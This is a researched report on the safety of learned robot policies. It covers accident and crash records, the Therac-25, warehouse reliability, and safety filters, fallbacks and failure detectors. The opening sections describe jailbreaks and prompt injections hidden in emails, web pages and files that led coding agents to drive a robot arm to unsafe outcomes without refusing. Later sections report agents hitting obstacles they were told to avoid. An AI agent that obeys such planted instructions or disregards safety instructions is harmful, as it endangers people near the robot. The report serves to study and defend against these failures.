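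The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes work by Jones and colleagues in which text attacks could make commonly used vision-language-action models produce any action in their range. The effects often lasted well beyond the first movement. The survey also covers attacks that work through the robot's surroundings, without any explicit malicious request. In one benchmark, these attacks succeeded 2.5 times as often as an earlier kind based on voice commands.

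Google DeepMind has published ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a test of how well models resist jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model ignore its safety rules. EconoTimes reports that the company released the test as open source on 10 November 2026 and that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of jailbreaks. DeepMind's earlier ASIMOV tests examined how well models understand physical danger. According to *ARC* (2026), models in those tests understood danger better from text than from video, and none reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot body.

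A 99.5% resistance rate is less protective than it sounds if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of working, an attacker has an even chance of success after 139 attempts and a 99% chance after about 920. The attempts may not be independent, though. If 1 prompt in 200 works every time and the rest never do, the attacker needs to find only one that works and can reuse it until the developer blocks it. The benchmark also measures resistance only to the kinds of attack it contains, so the rate may not apply to new ones.

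Attackers can also target a robot through the coding agent that controls it, because the agent reads emails, web pages and files while it works. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested three GPT models on 36 tasks with a simulated arm, running one of the models at three levels of reasoning effort. The robot reached an unsafe outcome in 72% to 94% of runs, depending on the model and reasoning effort. No model refused a task or asked for confirmation.

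| Source of the danger | Unsafe outcomes |
|---|---|
| A harmless request in a dangerous scene | 71–100% |
| A user who wants to cause harm | 50–100% |
| Instructions that an outsider hid in material the agent reads | 82–91% |

The percentages for hidden instructions come from only 11 tasks, so the lowest (82%) and highest (91%) differ by one task. With GPT-6 Astra, unsafe outcomes rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 94% at high effort. Sun and Zhang suggest that a more capable agent is more likely to finish a harmful task. They also ran five tasks once each on a physical arm, and all five ended in the harmful outcome. The danger therefore isn't confined to the simulator, but five runs are too few to show how often it would occur elsewhere.

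### Patching a program and retraining a policy

Hand-programmed robots have security holes too. A controller might accept commands from anyone on the factory network, or let an intruder raise the arm's speed limit, which could do as much damage as fooling a learned policy. Some of the weak points that Sun and Zhang identify, including configuration files and the driver software that connects a computer to the arm, also exist in robots with no learned parts.

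Hand-programmed robots differ from learned ones in how engineers repair them. If a program accepts commands without checking who sent them, an engineer can find the code responsible, add the check without changing anything else, and confirm that the program now rejects unsigned commands. But the patch only helps once it is installed, and factories may put that off because it means stopping production.

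Developers can train a learned policy on the images or instructions that fooled it, but a slightly different image may still fool it. Retraining may also change how the policy behaves elsewhere. For some networks, the verification methods described earlier can prove that no small change to a given image will cause a failure. These methods don't yet work for VLAs, and an attacker can also make larger changes.

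Ordinary security measures can help protect a learned robot, such as restricting who gives it instructions and keeping untrusted emails away from the agent that controls it. But a robot that works among people has to keep its cameras on, so these measures don't stop a passerby from fooling it with a printed pattern. Hand-written vision software has this weakness too, and a patch may not fix it. A light beam around the arm avoids the problem, because a printed pattern can't affect whether someone has broken the beam.

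## Accident and reliability records of robots in use

The trials described so far mostly kept people away from the robots, so we can't tell from them how often robots hurt people. Accident records come from daily use, where people are exposed to robots, and they include injuries and deaths. The oldest records cover hand-programmed robots, which set the standard that learned robots have to meet.

### Deaths and injuries around industrial robots

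In *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) found 41 deaths in 26 years. Of the robots involved, 83% were stationary. In 78% of cases, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance on the robot.

In 1984, a worker at a die-casting plant in Michigan entered a robot's restricted area, and the back of the moving robot crushed the worker against a fixed pole. This could have happened without any fault in the robot's program. The American public health agency CDC (1985) judged that the barrier was probably better at stopping people from wandering in than at stopping someone who meant to enter. Neither the victim nor the other workers seemed to have recognised the danger of the pole.

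Unexpected restarts can be just as dangerous. A robot waiting for a signal looks switched off. If a part jams, the program may pause until a sensor detects that the way is clear. A worker who reaches in and pulls the part out triggers the sensor, and the program carries on as written while the worker is still within reach of the arm. Factories guard against this by having workers cut the power and lock the switch before they go in, but that fails if someone skips the step to save a few minutes.

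Injuries are more common than deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* identified 77 accidents in the severe injury reports that American employers filed from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54, and mostly amputated fingers or broke bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet. The study recommends collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot, since a sensor designed to detect a whole person may miss fingers in a gripper.

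These counts are uncertain. EHS Today reported that researchers at NIOSH, the US workplace safety institute, found at least 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, 20 more than Layne found over a slightly longer period. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* explains that injury records have no standard code for robots and lack details of how an accident happened.

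Either count is small compared with the number of robots. If an average of 150,000 robots were at work in the United States during those years (an assumed round figure), 41 deaths would be one per 95,000 robot-years. But this rate is a poor measure of how often the programs made a dangerous movement, because fences kept people out nearly all the time, and a dangerous movement doesn't appear in accident records if nobody is standing in the way.

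### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), couldn't be fenced off from patients because they had to lie under it. It wasn't a robot in the usual sense, but its hand-written program moved equipment and fired a beam that could kill. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, which killed at least three of them. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents in a 1993 paper, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

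The machine had two modes. In electron mode, it treated the patient directly with a weak electron beam. In X-ray mode, it used a beam about 100 times as strong, which hit a metal target and produced X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. The main danger was that the machine might fire the strong beam without the target in place.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electron. The program had already begun setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds, and a flaw in the code made it miss changes during that time. The turntable moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength, and the patient received an overdose. The screen displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain, and a dose reading that was far too low. The operator was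 used to harmless error messages and pressed the key to proceed, which gave the patient a second overdose. The patient died five months later, and the same error killed another patient at the hospital that spring.

The hospital had treated more than 500 patients with the machine before the first of these overdoses. By the 3/n rule, 500 patients without an overdose show only that the rate is below 0.6%. The fault also occurred only when the operator finished the correction within eight seconds, which took practice. AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce it at first, but the hospital's physicist and the operator did by practising the keystrokes until they were fast enough.

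A different bug caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington. The program used a one-byte variable to record whether it still had to check the position of the equipment, and zero meant no check was needed. On each pass through a loop, the program added 1 to the variable. A byte can only hold numbers up to 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with nothing between it and the patient. AECL fixed the bug by having the program set the variable to a constant nonzero value instead of adding 1.

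AECL's safety analysis had put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without evidence for that figure. The company had also left out hardware interlocks that an older model, the Therac-20, used to block a dangerous beam. The Therac-20's software had the same editing fault, but on that machine it only blew fuses.

Therac-25 shows that readable code can be unsafe. Engineers could have found both faults by reading the program, but they didn't. After someone found the faults, the engineers could say exactly which conditions triggered each one and which lines to change.

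### Why warehouse failures are cheap

Warehouse robots fail far more often than the Therac-25 did, but the worst result is usually a late parcel. Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) reports that Amazon has more than a million robots. Most carry shelves or parcels, and only a few thousand are arms that pick up items. Amazon expects to more than double its number of arms in 2026.

Roboticists interviewed for Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) put the reliability of warehouse picking robots above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%. Amazon's papers report lower figures for its robot Vulcan, which stores items on fabric shelves and takes them out. For one of these papers, *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), people checked the outcome of 100,000 attempts to store an item.

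| Outcome | Attempts | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Item stored correctly | 85,859 | None |
| Item not stored, but still in the gripper | 9,311 | Lost time |
| Item fell to the floor | 3,767 | Someone has to deal with it |
| Other defect, such as an item sticking out | 819 | Possible trouble later |
| Item damaged | 244 | Loss of the item |

The version of Vulcan that takes items out had a similar record. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, reports that the robot received 6,561 requests between January and March 2025. It attempted 5,157 and succeeded in 4,690, which is 90.9% of attempts but 71.5% of requests. In most of the other cases, the robot couldn't identify the item or find a safe way to grip it, so it left the job to a person.

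These figures could still fit the roboticists' estimate, which covered other robots too and may have counted failures differently. If only damaged items count as failures, Vulcan avoided failure in 99.8% of storing attempts and 99.9% of picking attempts. A robot storing 224 items an hour for 20 hours a day would still damage about 13 items a day and drop almost 200.

Such a robot would be poorly suited to a home, but Amazon has designed the warehouse so that these failures have minor consequences. Rivière and Denain note that Vulcan works in a zone without people, so a falling box can't hit anyone. If there isn't enough room on the shelf, the robot can keep hold of the item and send it back for another attempt. Amazon says Vulcan can detect when it can't move an item and signal a human partner to take over.

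The robot also gets easier work than a person would. Before sending a shelf to Vulcan, software checks photographs of it and rejects items that are hidden or hard to grip. Without this check, Vulcan failed to plan a pick for more than 60% of requests, compared with 19% with it. Each failure means another trip for the shelf, and Park and colleagues warn that these extra trips could cause congestion on the warehouse floor.

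Engineers can let a robot take more risks when its failures do little harm. Elastic bands hold items on the shelves, and in 4.8% of storing attempts Vulcan failed to pull them fully aside. It was programmed to go ahead anyway, because 60% of these attempts still succeeded and trying took only a few more seconds. The bands sometimes flung the item back out, and incomplete opening caused 19% of all item falls. Hudson and colleagues say that this behaviour has to change as Amazon installs more robots. The same rule would be unacceptable for a robot holding a pan of hot oil, because a failure could burn someone.

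### Learned and written methods in service

Amazon has also compared hand-written rules with a learned model in daily operation. Its Robin arms lift parcels from a pile with suction cups. Engineers first wrote rules for choosing which parcel to take, such as picking the one with the largest visible area. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) describes a learned model that predicts whether a pick will work and helps rank the possible picks.

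According to Huxiu, each method made about 1.16 million picks in a production test. The best hand-programmed method succeeded 92.28% of the time and the learned one 93.73%, or about a fifth fewer failures. With so many picks, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The learned model only helps choose the pick, though, so the test doesn't show that a policy controlling the whole movement would do as well.

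A learned model also helped Vulcan store items faster. In a test by Hudson and colleagues, a robot stored 326 items an hour using learned predictions of risk, compared with 308 using fixed rules. But with a learned model, engineers have to keep collecting new training data as they change the robot's behaviour.

Park and colleagues have begun testing learned policies for picking itself. In early tests on a real robot, the learned policies succeeded as often as hand-written movements and sometimes recovered from near-failures. The engineers found them harder to diagnose and repair, for the reasons described earlier. But they expect hand-written fixes to become less efficient, because the remaining failures increasingly have separate causes, and there may eventually be too many to repair one at a time.

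Amazon said in December 2026 that its FAR-1 model was already controlling about 500 production robots. If each made 5,000 moves a day, the fleet would make 2.5 million, and a failure that occurs once in a million moves, such as a dropped item, would happen two or three times a day. Amazon could therefore measure the rate of rare drops quickly, but it would learn much less about injuries if the robots worked behind fences, away from people.

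Amazon reported 8.5% fewer injuries at its robotic warehouses than at its other warehouses in 2023 (Fortune, 2024). This is weak evidence about the safety of the robots, because the buildings may also differ in their products, staff and pace of work. Robots can also affect injuries without touching anyone. They can reduce them by taking over work on ladders, or increase them by bringing goods to people faster than they can comfortably handle.

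### The driverless-taxi record

Driverless taxis can't keep people out of their working area, and they have the largest public crash record of any robots that work among people. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has the longest record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reported in September that, over this distance, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same five metropolitan areas. They also had 95% fewer serious-injury crashes, 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists. The comparison includes every crash, whoever was at fault.

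Waymo publishes both the number and the percentage of crashes avoided, which together give approximate crash counts. The serious-injury figures come from Waymo's safety dashboard for March 2026, when the total distance driven was about 220 million miles.

| | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes, 270 million miles | about 1,026 | about 185 |
| Serious-injury crashes, 220 million miles | about 50 | about 3 |

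The first result is far too large to be chance. The second depends on only about three crashes, and a count of three is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. The reduction could therefore be anywhere from about 82% to 99%, even if the human figure is exactly right. At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in fewer than three deaths over 270 million miles, so the record is still too short to establish much about deaths.

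Most of the dispute is about the human baseline. People don't report every minor crash, while Waymo has to report its crashes to federal regulators. Waymo (2023) acknowledged that a fair comparison must count the same kinds of events and account for road type, traffic, weather and time of day. Waymo's current comparison uses human crash rates on surface streets.

Quartz (2026) reports the objection that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo also decides which cities to enter and when to suspend service, whereas many people have to drive home in a storm. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete.

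Only a very large error in the baseline would reverse the result for injuries. If the true human rate were two-thirds of Waymo's estimate, people would have had about 684 injury crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's 185 would still be 73% fewer. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a careful driver would do better than average, but would need to have less than a fifth of the average number of injury crashes to match Waymo.

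Insurance claims provide a partial check on the crash data because they don't share its dependence on police reports. In a 2024 study, the reinsurance company Swiss Re found two injury claims in 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. Waymo helped write the study, so it wasn't fully independent.

Many versions of the software drove these 270 million miles. Suppose the latest version has driven 5 million. At human rates, it would have had about 19 injury crashes, only about one of them serious. Waymo could therefore soon tell if an update had raised injury crashes to the human rate, but it could take much longer to notice the same change in serious injury crashes.

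*Humans are very reliable agents*, an essay discussed below, points out that self-driving systems have combined several learned models within a larger framework. Engineers also write rules and checks for such a system, choose its sensors and decide where it may drive. A crash count measures the combined result of these models and choices, so it can't show whether a learned policy would be equally safe on its own.

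### One error in every car

A fleet can have a low crash rate and still repeat the same dangerous mistake. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, then counted 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses since the start of the school year.

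Waymo changed the software, and in December it formally recalled about 3,000 vehicles. It could send the correction to its whole fleet over the air, whereas the owner of an ordinary recalled car might have to take it to a garage. But the school district reported more illegal passes after Waymo said it had changed the software. In January 2026 a second federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, opened its own investigation.

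The 19 passes would not have affected the injury figures, because no child was hurt. They were still a serious warning, since the law requires drivers to stop because a child may step out from in front of the bus. Austin could count the violations because its buses had cameras. Other repeated errors may go unnoticed if no camera records them.

An earlier recall, in May 2025, covered about 1,200 Waymo vehicles that could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo had already updated the software by then. Here too, cars in different places had the same fault because they ran the same software. Human drivers don't become more likely to misjudge a gate because another driver has done so. Shared software also means that a successful update improves every car overnight.

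### How reliable are human drivers?

*Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people underrate human reliability. American drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If they make 100 decisions a mile, that is one fatal error in 10 billion decisions. The essay compares this with the best results for neural networks at the time, such as 99.9% accuracy at reading handwritten digits and 99.997% reliability in a text-generation project meant to avoid rare failures. By this estimate, the networks were around five orders of magnitude worse than people.

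The same arithmetic can be applied to Waymo's robot cars. At 100 decisions a mile, they had made 27 billion decisions by June 2026, with one injury crash for every 146 million. Human drivers would have had one for every 26 million. The argument was right about how demanding the human standard is, but a system containing neural networks has since avoided injury crashes better than human drivers on the roads where Waymo operates.

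The essay's comparison was also less direct than it looked, as several commenters objected. A misread digit counts as an error immediately, but most driving errors are harmless because the driver can correct them. Likewise, a car's detector can miss a pedestrian in one camera image and find them in the next, well before the car reaches them. One commenter added that people slow down when they see something they don't understand. Others credited the engineers who design roads and cars to tolerate mistakes. Wide lanes and crash barriers help driverless cars too.

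The standard is harder to define for a particular accident. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from 17 to under 6 miles per hour before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14, according to its model. That is a good argument about reaction time, but a cautious person might have driven more slowly past a school at drop-off time. NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the car had been careful enough.

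The essay's last warning is that engineering for greater reliability might produce AI systems that are almost always safe but fail catastrophically in conditions nobody anticipated. This is harder to dismiss, because the crash record can't rule it out. A fleet could drive hundreds of millions of miles safely before first encountering a rare condition that makes every car fail together.

### Humanoids and missing records

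Much less public accident data exists for humanoid robots than for cars. A car's odometer records how far it has driven, and a serious crash usually leads to a police report. If a humanoid knocks over a warehouse worker, the employer may record only that the worker fell. The CDC warns that injuries involving newer kinds of robot are poorly documented.

Even a complete list of injuries needs exposure hours, the time robots spend within reach of people. Without them, a robot can look far safer than the evidence shows. Suppose 1,000 humanoids each work 20 hours a day for a year without injuring anyone. Their maker could announce 7.3 million hours without an injury, which by the 3/n rule would put the rate below about one in 2.4 million hours. But if people were within reach for only ten minutes a day, the robots had about 61,000 hours of exposure, and the upper bound is one injury in about 20,000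 hours near people. A customer who wants the robot to work beside staff all day needs the second figure.

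## Limiting a learned policy with checks, fallbacks and human help

A robot that works beside staff all day needs protection that doesn't depend on its policy being right every time. The usual approach is to let the learned policy do the task and add a smaller component that limits what it can do. Engineers can't prove much about a network with 3 billion weights, but they may be able to prove that a few lines of arithmetic are correct, or test them thoroughly. The limits then hold whatever the policy commands, as long as the component's assumptions are true.

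More training doesn't seem to be a good substitute for limiting a learned policy. *SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which ten times as many collision-free demonstrations lowered the collision rate by less than three percentage points.

### A speed limit that changes with distance

Suppose a wheeled robot is d metres from a person and moving towards them at v metres per second. If it can brake at a metres per second squared, it needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. The spare distance is

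h = d − v²/(2a)

The robot can stop in time as long as h is zero or more. Like the earlier function for the gripper, h is a barrier function, but here positive values are safe. With d = 1 m and a = 2 m/s², the speed limit is 2 m/s. When d drops to 25 cm, the limit falls to 1 m/s.

A safety filter has to act before h reaches zero. A common rule lets h shrink no faster than k × h per second, where engineers choose k. For this robot, the rule becomes

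acceleration ≤ a × (kh/v − 1)

With k = 2 and a person 1 m away, h is 0.75 at 1 m/s, and the policy may still accelerate at up to 1 m/s². At 1.6 m/s it has to brake at 1.1 m/s² or harder, and at 2 m/s it has to brake fully. The filter passes on the policy's command unchanged if it satisfies the rule, and otherwise substitutes the nearest command that does.

The 2 m/s limit assumes that the person stands still and the brakes respond instantly. Less generous assumptions lower it considerably.

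| Assumption, with the person 1 m away | Speed limit |
|---|---|
| Person stands still, robot brakes at once | 2.0 m/s |
| Robot takes 0.2 seconds to start braking | 1.6 m/s |
| Person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| Both | 0.6 m/s |

The filter also needs a value for d, which on many robots a trained network estimates from camera images. If the network estimates that someone is 1 m away when they are 70 cm away, a robot moving at 2 m/s will hit them at about 1.1 m/s. Engineers can subtract a margin from the estimate to cover errors of a known size, but no margin helps if the network misses the person completely, because the filter then has no distance to use. If the filter and the policy rely on the same network, glare on the lens can cause both to fail at once.

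Xu and colleagues tested one such filter, AEGIS, on SafeLIBERO, a set of 32 simulated tabletop tasks with an obstacle in each scene. A run counts as a collision if the obstacle moves by more than 1 mm. The VLA π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of runs by itself and in 68.9% with the filter. Since a filter with perfect information shouldn't allow any collisions, some assumption must have failed in the other 31%, perhaps about where the obstacle was or how much space the arm took up.

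The filter also raised average task success from 57.8% to 67.5%, but on tasks with two subgoals it lowered success from 54.3% to 46.3%. Xu and colleagues explain that a filter can block a movement but can't provide a better route. The policy may keep trying to go through the obstacle.

### Switching to a trusted controller

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described a design called Simplex, which replaces the whole controller when necessary. A complicated controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches to a simple, well-understood backup while the backup can still recover control.

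The earlier gripper example shows where the switch has to happen. In each step, the distance grew by 10% and the motor could correct at most 50 mm. The hand-written controller could recover only from less than 500 mm away. At worst, the learned policy pushes the full 50 mm in the wrong direction, which takes the gripper from x mm away to 1.1x + 50 mm away in one step. That stays below 500 mm if x is no more than 409 mm, so the monitor lets the policy act up to 409 mm and switches to the hand-written controller beyond that.

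This guarantee covers every possible policy, including one built to drive the gripper away. It depends on the 10%, the 50 mm, the measurement of x, and engineers knowing the region from which the fallback works. That region is easy to calculate for one variable but very hard for a robot with dozens of joints.

### Limits on force, speed and separation

Engineers can also limit the harm a robot could do by choosing weak motors, capping its speed or keeping people at a distance. If the moving part of an arm has an effective mass of 10 kg, it carries 20 joules of kinetic energy at 2 m/s and about 0.3 joules at 0.25 m/s. Light beams, fences and hardware interlocks like the Therac-20's serve the same purpose.

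These limits are usually the easiest to trust because they rest on mechanical facts that engineers can measure, such as a motor's maximum torque. But they don't cover everything, since a push of 50 newtons may be harmless through a flat rubber pad but dangerous through the tip of a screwdriver.

Gravity is another problem for robots with legs. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains that force limits work for conventional robots, whose main danger is a collision, but that a humanoid weighing 150 pounds (68 kg) can also fall. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m up, a fall releases about 600 joules, however weak the humanoid's motors are. This is 30 times the energy of the fast-moving arm.

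### Robots that fall when they stop

Cutting the power is a trusted fallback for a fixed arm but not for a standing humanoid, which may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

Digit is a humanoid robot made by the American company Agility Robotics. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, one version had a safety controller outside the robot, and Digit fell if communication with it failed. The company then put a separate safety computer on board, which can intervene when the main software makes a bad decision. It also added a "category 1" stop, which, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, keeps power to the motors while the robot slows down and cuts it only afterwards. Even with these changes, Agility kept its working robots behind physical barriers.

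Its newest model, Digit 5, is supposed to work without them. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the robot, unveiled in September, detects nearby people and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner. This is a sensible fallback because a robot that is already low won't fall far if it loses power.

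Lowering itself only works if the robot detects the person early enough. Suppose Digit 5 needs two seconds to lower itself. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in that time, so a person who appears round a corner 1.5 m away will reach the robot while it is still moving. Agility uses trained networks to detect people, and says it wants to measure how often the networks fail and to keep monitoring them in use. The company has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, but its earlier models worked behind barriers, so those hours are weak evidence of how well Digit 5 will detect people.

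A humanoid sometimes can't stop safely, for instance in the middle of a fast turn. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trains a network in simulation to predict whether the fallback controller, taking over at that moment, would bring the robot to a safe position without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint pushed past its limit. The paper uses a learned prediction because nobody can calculate the answer exactly for such a complicated machine.

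Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained both the stopping controller and the check that decides whether to use it. One network estimates the probability that a stop will succeed, and another estimates how close the robot is to falling. The robot tries to stop upright only if both estimates have been favourable over several recent steps. Otherwise it enters a damping mode, in which the joints resist movement and the robot goes down.

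The stopping controller brought a simulated humanoid to a safe halt from 96.4% of 179,650 starting poses taken from recordings of human movement. Success stayed above 94% when the robot was moving at less than 2 m/s. The check wrongly approved 3.89% of the stops that would have failed, and 99.78% of the stops it approved succeeded. If those rates apply to the same poses, the check approved only about 65% of the stops that would have worked, so the robot would often have gone down when it could have stayed on its feet.

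That may be worth accepting to avoid worse falls. But the fallback here is itself a learned policy, and its reliability has been measured as a success rate, not proved. Sha's design was meant to fall back on something simpler than the controller it protects.

### Detecting failures as they happen

Filters and fallbacks respond to conditions that engineers have specified in advance. A run-time failure detector checks for signs that the policy is going wrong in other ways and raises an alarm so the robot can stop or ask for help.

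Suppose a robot takes 10,000 actions and 100 of them fail. A detector that catches 95% of failures misses 5. If it also raises a false alarm on 1% of the 9,900 good actions, it causes 99 needless stops, so only about half of its alarms are real. That share falls sharply as failures become rarer, even if the detector stays equally accurate.

| Failures in 10,000 actions | Failures caught, on average | Needless stops | Share of alarms that are real |
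|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 100 | 1% |

So improving a policy makes its detector less useful to the people who answer the alarms. They could raise the alarm threshold to reduce needless stops, but the detector would then miss more failures.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a 2026 Stanford dissertation by Christopher Agia, describes a two-part detector called Sentinel, whose first part looks for erratic behaviour. Policies often predict a new chunk of actions before finishing the last one, so successive predictions overlap in time. These predictions can conflict, for example if one takes the arm to the left of an obstacle and the next takes it to the right. Sentinel samples many possible chunks each time, measures how much successive sets differ where they overlap, and adds up the differences over the run. It raises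 an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set from successful runs.

A policy can also fail consistently, for example by confidently putting an object in the wrong place. The second part therefore sends video of the run to a general-purpose model, GPT-4o, and asks whether the robot is making progress. Its replies took 14 seconds on average, which is fast enough to notice a stalled robot but far too slow to prevent a collision.

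Agia tested Sentinel on a real robot that pushed a chair into place, using 10 failed and 10 successful runs.

| | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Check for erratic actions | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-4o watching the video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Sentinel (both) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

In the failed runs, Sentinel's first alarm came an average of 9.6 seconds after the start. Because there were so few runs, the 95% upper bound is 26% for the share of failures missed and 39% for false alarms. The method for setting the threshold guarantees a limit on false alarms from Sentinel's first part, provided that future successful runs resemble the ones used to set it, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on missed failures.

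The dissertation also shows why a detector shouldn't flag everything unfamiliar. In a simulated box-closing task with boxes unlike those in training, the policy still succeeded 41% of the time. Detectors that compared camera images with those from earlier successful runs raised an alarm on all of these successes.

Longer tasks are harder to monitor. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change if the robot carries out its next actions. A second network turns the sequence of predictions into a failure score. It learns from recorded runs labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark the moment when each run went wrong. The threshold for this score changes over the course of a run.

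Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5.

| Simulated benchmark | Average steps in a successful run | Foresight's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 | 0.94 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 0.80 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 0.78 |

These scores are somewhat optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues tried several alarm settings and reported the best. Even with these scores, in 1,000 household tasks with 100 failures, a detector that caught 78% of failures and raised false alarms on 22% of successes would miss 22 failures and interrupt 198 tasks that were going well. That might be acceptable for a robot that can pause harmlessly, but it would not be enough as the only protection for someone standing next to the robot.

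On physical robots, Foresight gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one 87 to 93% of the time with three of the four policies tested. A simpler version that scored each moment separately did little better than chance. An object on the table is normal before the robot picks it up but a sign of failure just afterwards, so the detector has to use information from earlier moments.

Both detectors are designed to detect task failure. A robot that knocks over a bottle but completes the task may not trigger an alarm, because the runs used to set the threshold could include some in which the robot completed the task unsafely.

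### Tracing a failure back to demonstrations

An alarm doesn't explain what went wrong. To use CUPID, Agia's method for tracing failures to training demonstrations, engineers run the policy several times and score each run as +1 for success or −1 for failure. For every action in those runs, the method estimates how much more likely the action would have become if training had given a particular demonstration slightly more weight. Leaving out a constant factor, it then calculates

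influence of a demonstration = average of (run's score × total effect on the run's actions)

Suppose one demonstration has a total effect of 0.2 on the actions in a successful run and 0.5 on those in a failed run. Its influence is (0.2 − 0.5)/2 = −0.15, which suggests it does more harm than good. Engineers can remove demonstrations with strongly negative influence or use the same calculation to choose which new ones to add.

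Retraining the policy without each demonstration in turn would be more accurate, but would take far too long with hundreds of demonstrations. CUPID's estimate assumes small changes to the training data, and it can't identify a cause that is absent from the data, such as a situation that nobody demonstrated.

### Language models as planners and supervisors

When a coding agent controls the robot, telling it to be careful has little effect. Xu and colleagues gave agents the SafeLIBERO tasks and explicitly told them not to touch the obstacle. The agents identified the obstacle and mentioned it in their reasoning, but often drove the arm into it anyway.

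The researchers added two checks, which they call a harness. Before the arm moves, the agent has to propose a route as a series of points. Ordinary code outside the language model rejects any route that passes within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it, and the agent has to try again. The second check requires the gripper to approach from the side away from the obstacle when it picks up or releases something right beside the obstacle. Each row of the table gives results for GPT-6 Astra over 320 runs.

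| | Task completed | Obstacle untouched | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 34.4% | 62.5% | 30.9% |
| With stored skills and a VLA | 50.0% | 34.4% | 18.8% |
| With the two checks as well | 81.2% | 91.9% | 78.1% |

Giving the agent more skills made it more dangerous. Those skills came from scenes without obstacles, and the agent tended to replay them unchanged. The checks improved both safety and task success, because the agent could look for another route after a rejection. A filter like AEGIS can't do this. Over 40 trials on a real arm, the checks raised the share of runs without a collision from 45% to 82.5% for an agent using GPT-5.5.

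About 8% of Astra's simulated runs still ended in a collision. The checks depend on a trained network, SAM 3, to outline the obstacle, so they share the filter's weakness. The tests also used stationary objects, such as milk cartons and mugs, whereas a person's arm can move into a route after the code has approved it.

A language model can also supervise a VLA, accepting its proposed movements or replacing them. Berman and colleagues tried this with the VLA MolmoAct, and on 40 familiar tasks every model they tested did worse than MolmoAct alone. Claude Mythos Preview reduced performance more than some weaker models did because it overrode good movements too often. On the three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone, several models sometimes succeeded, and Mythos Preview solved a substantial share. A supervisor is therefore most useful when the VLA can't do the task alone, but it has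 to recognise when that is the case.

Slow responses limit what such a supervisor can do for safety. Without extended reasoning, the models usually took 5 to 15 seconds to respond to one or two images. A robot moving at 1 m/s travels 5 to 15 m in that time. When the researchers let models steer a real four-legged robot, one model walked it into a small bin, which it dragged for a couple of metres. Another model detected its target's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at it. A person had to stop the robot both times.

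### Calling a person

People can either watch a robot and stop it when it is about to do something dangerous, or wait until it asks for help.

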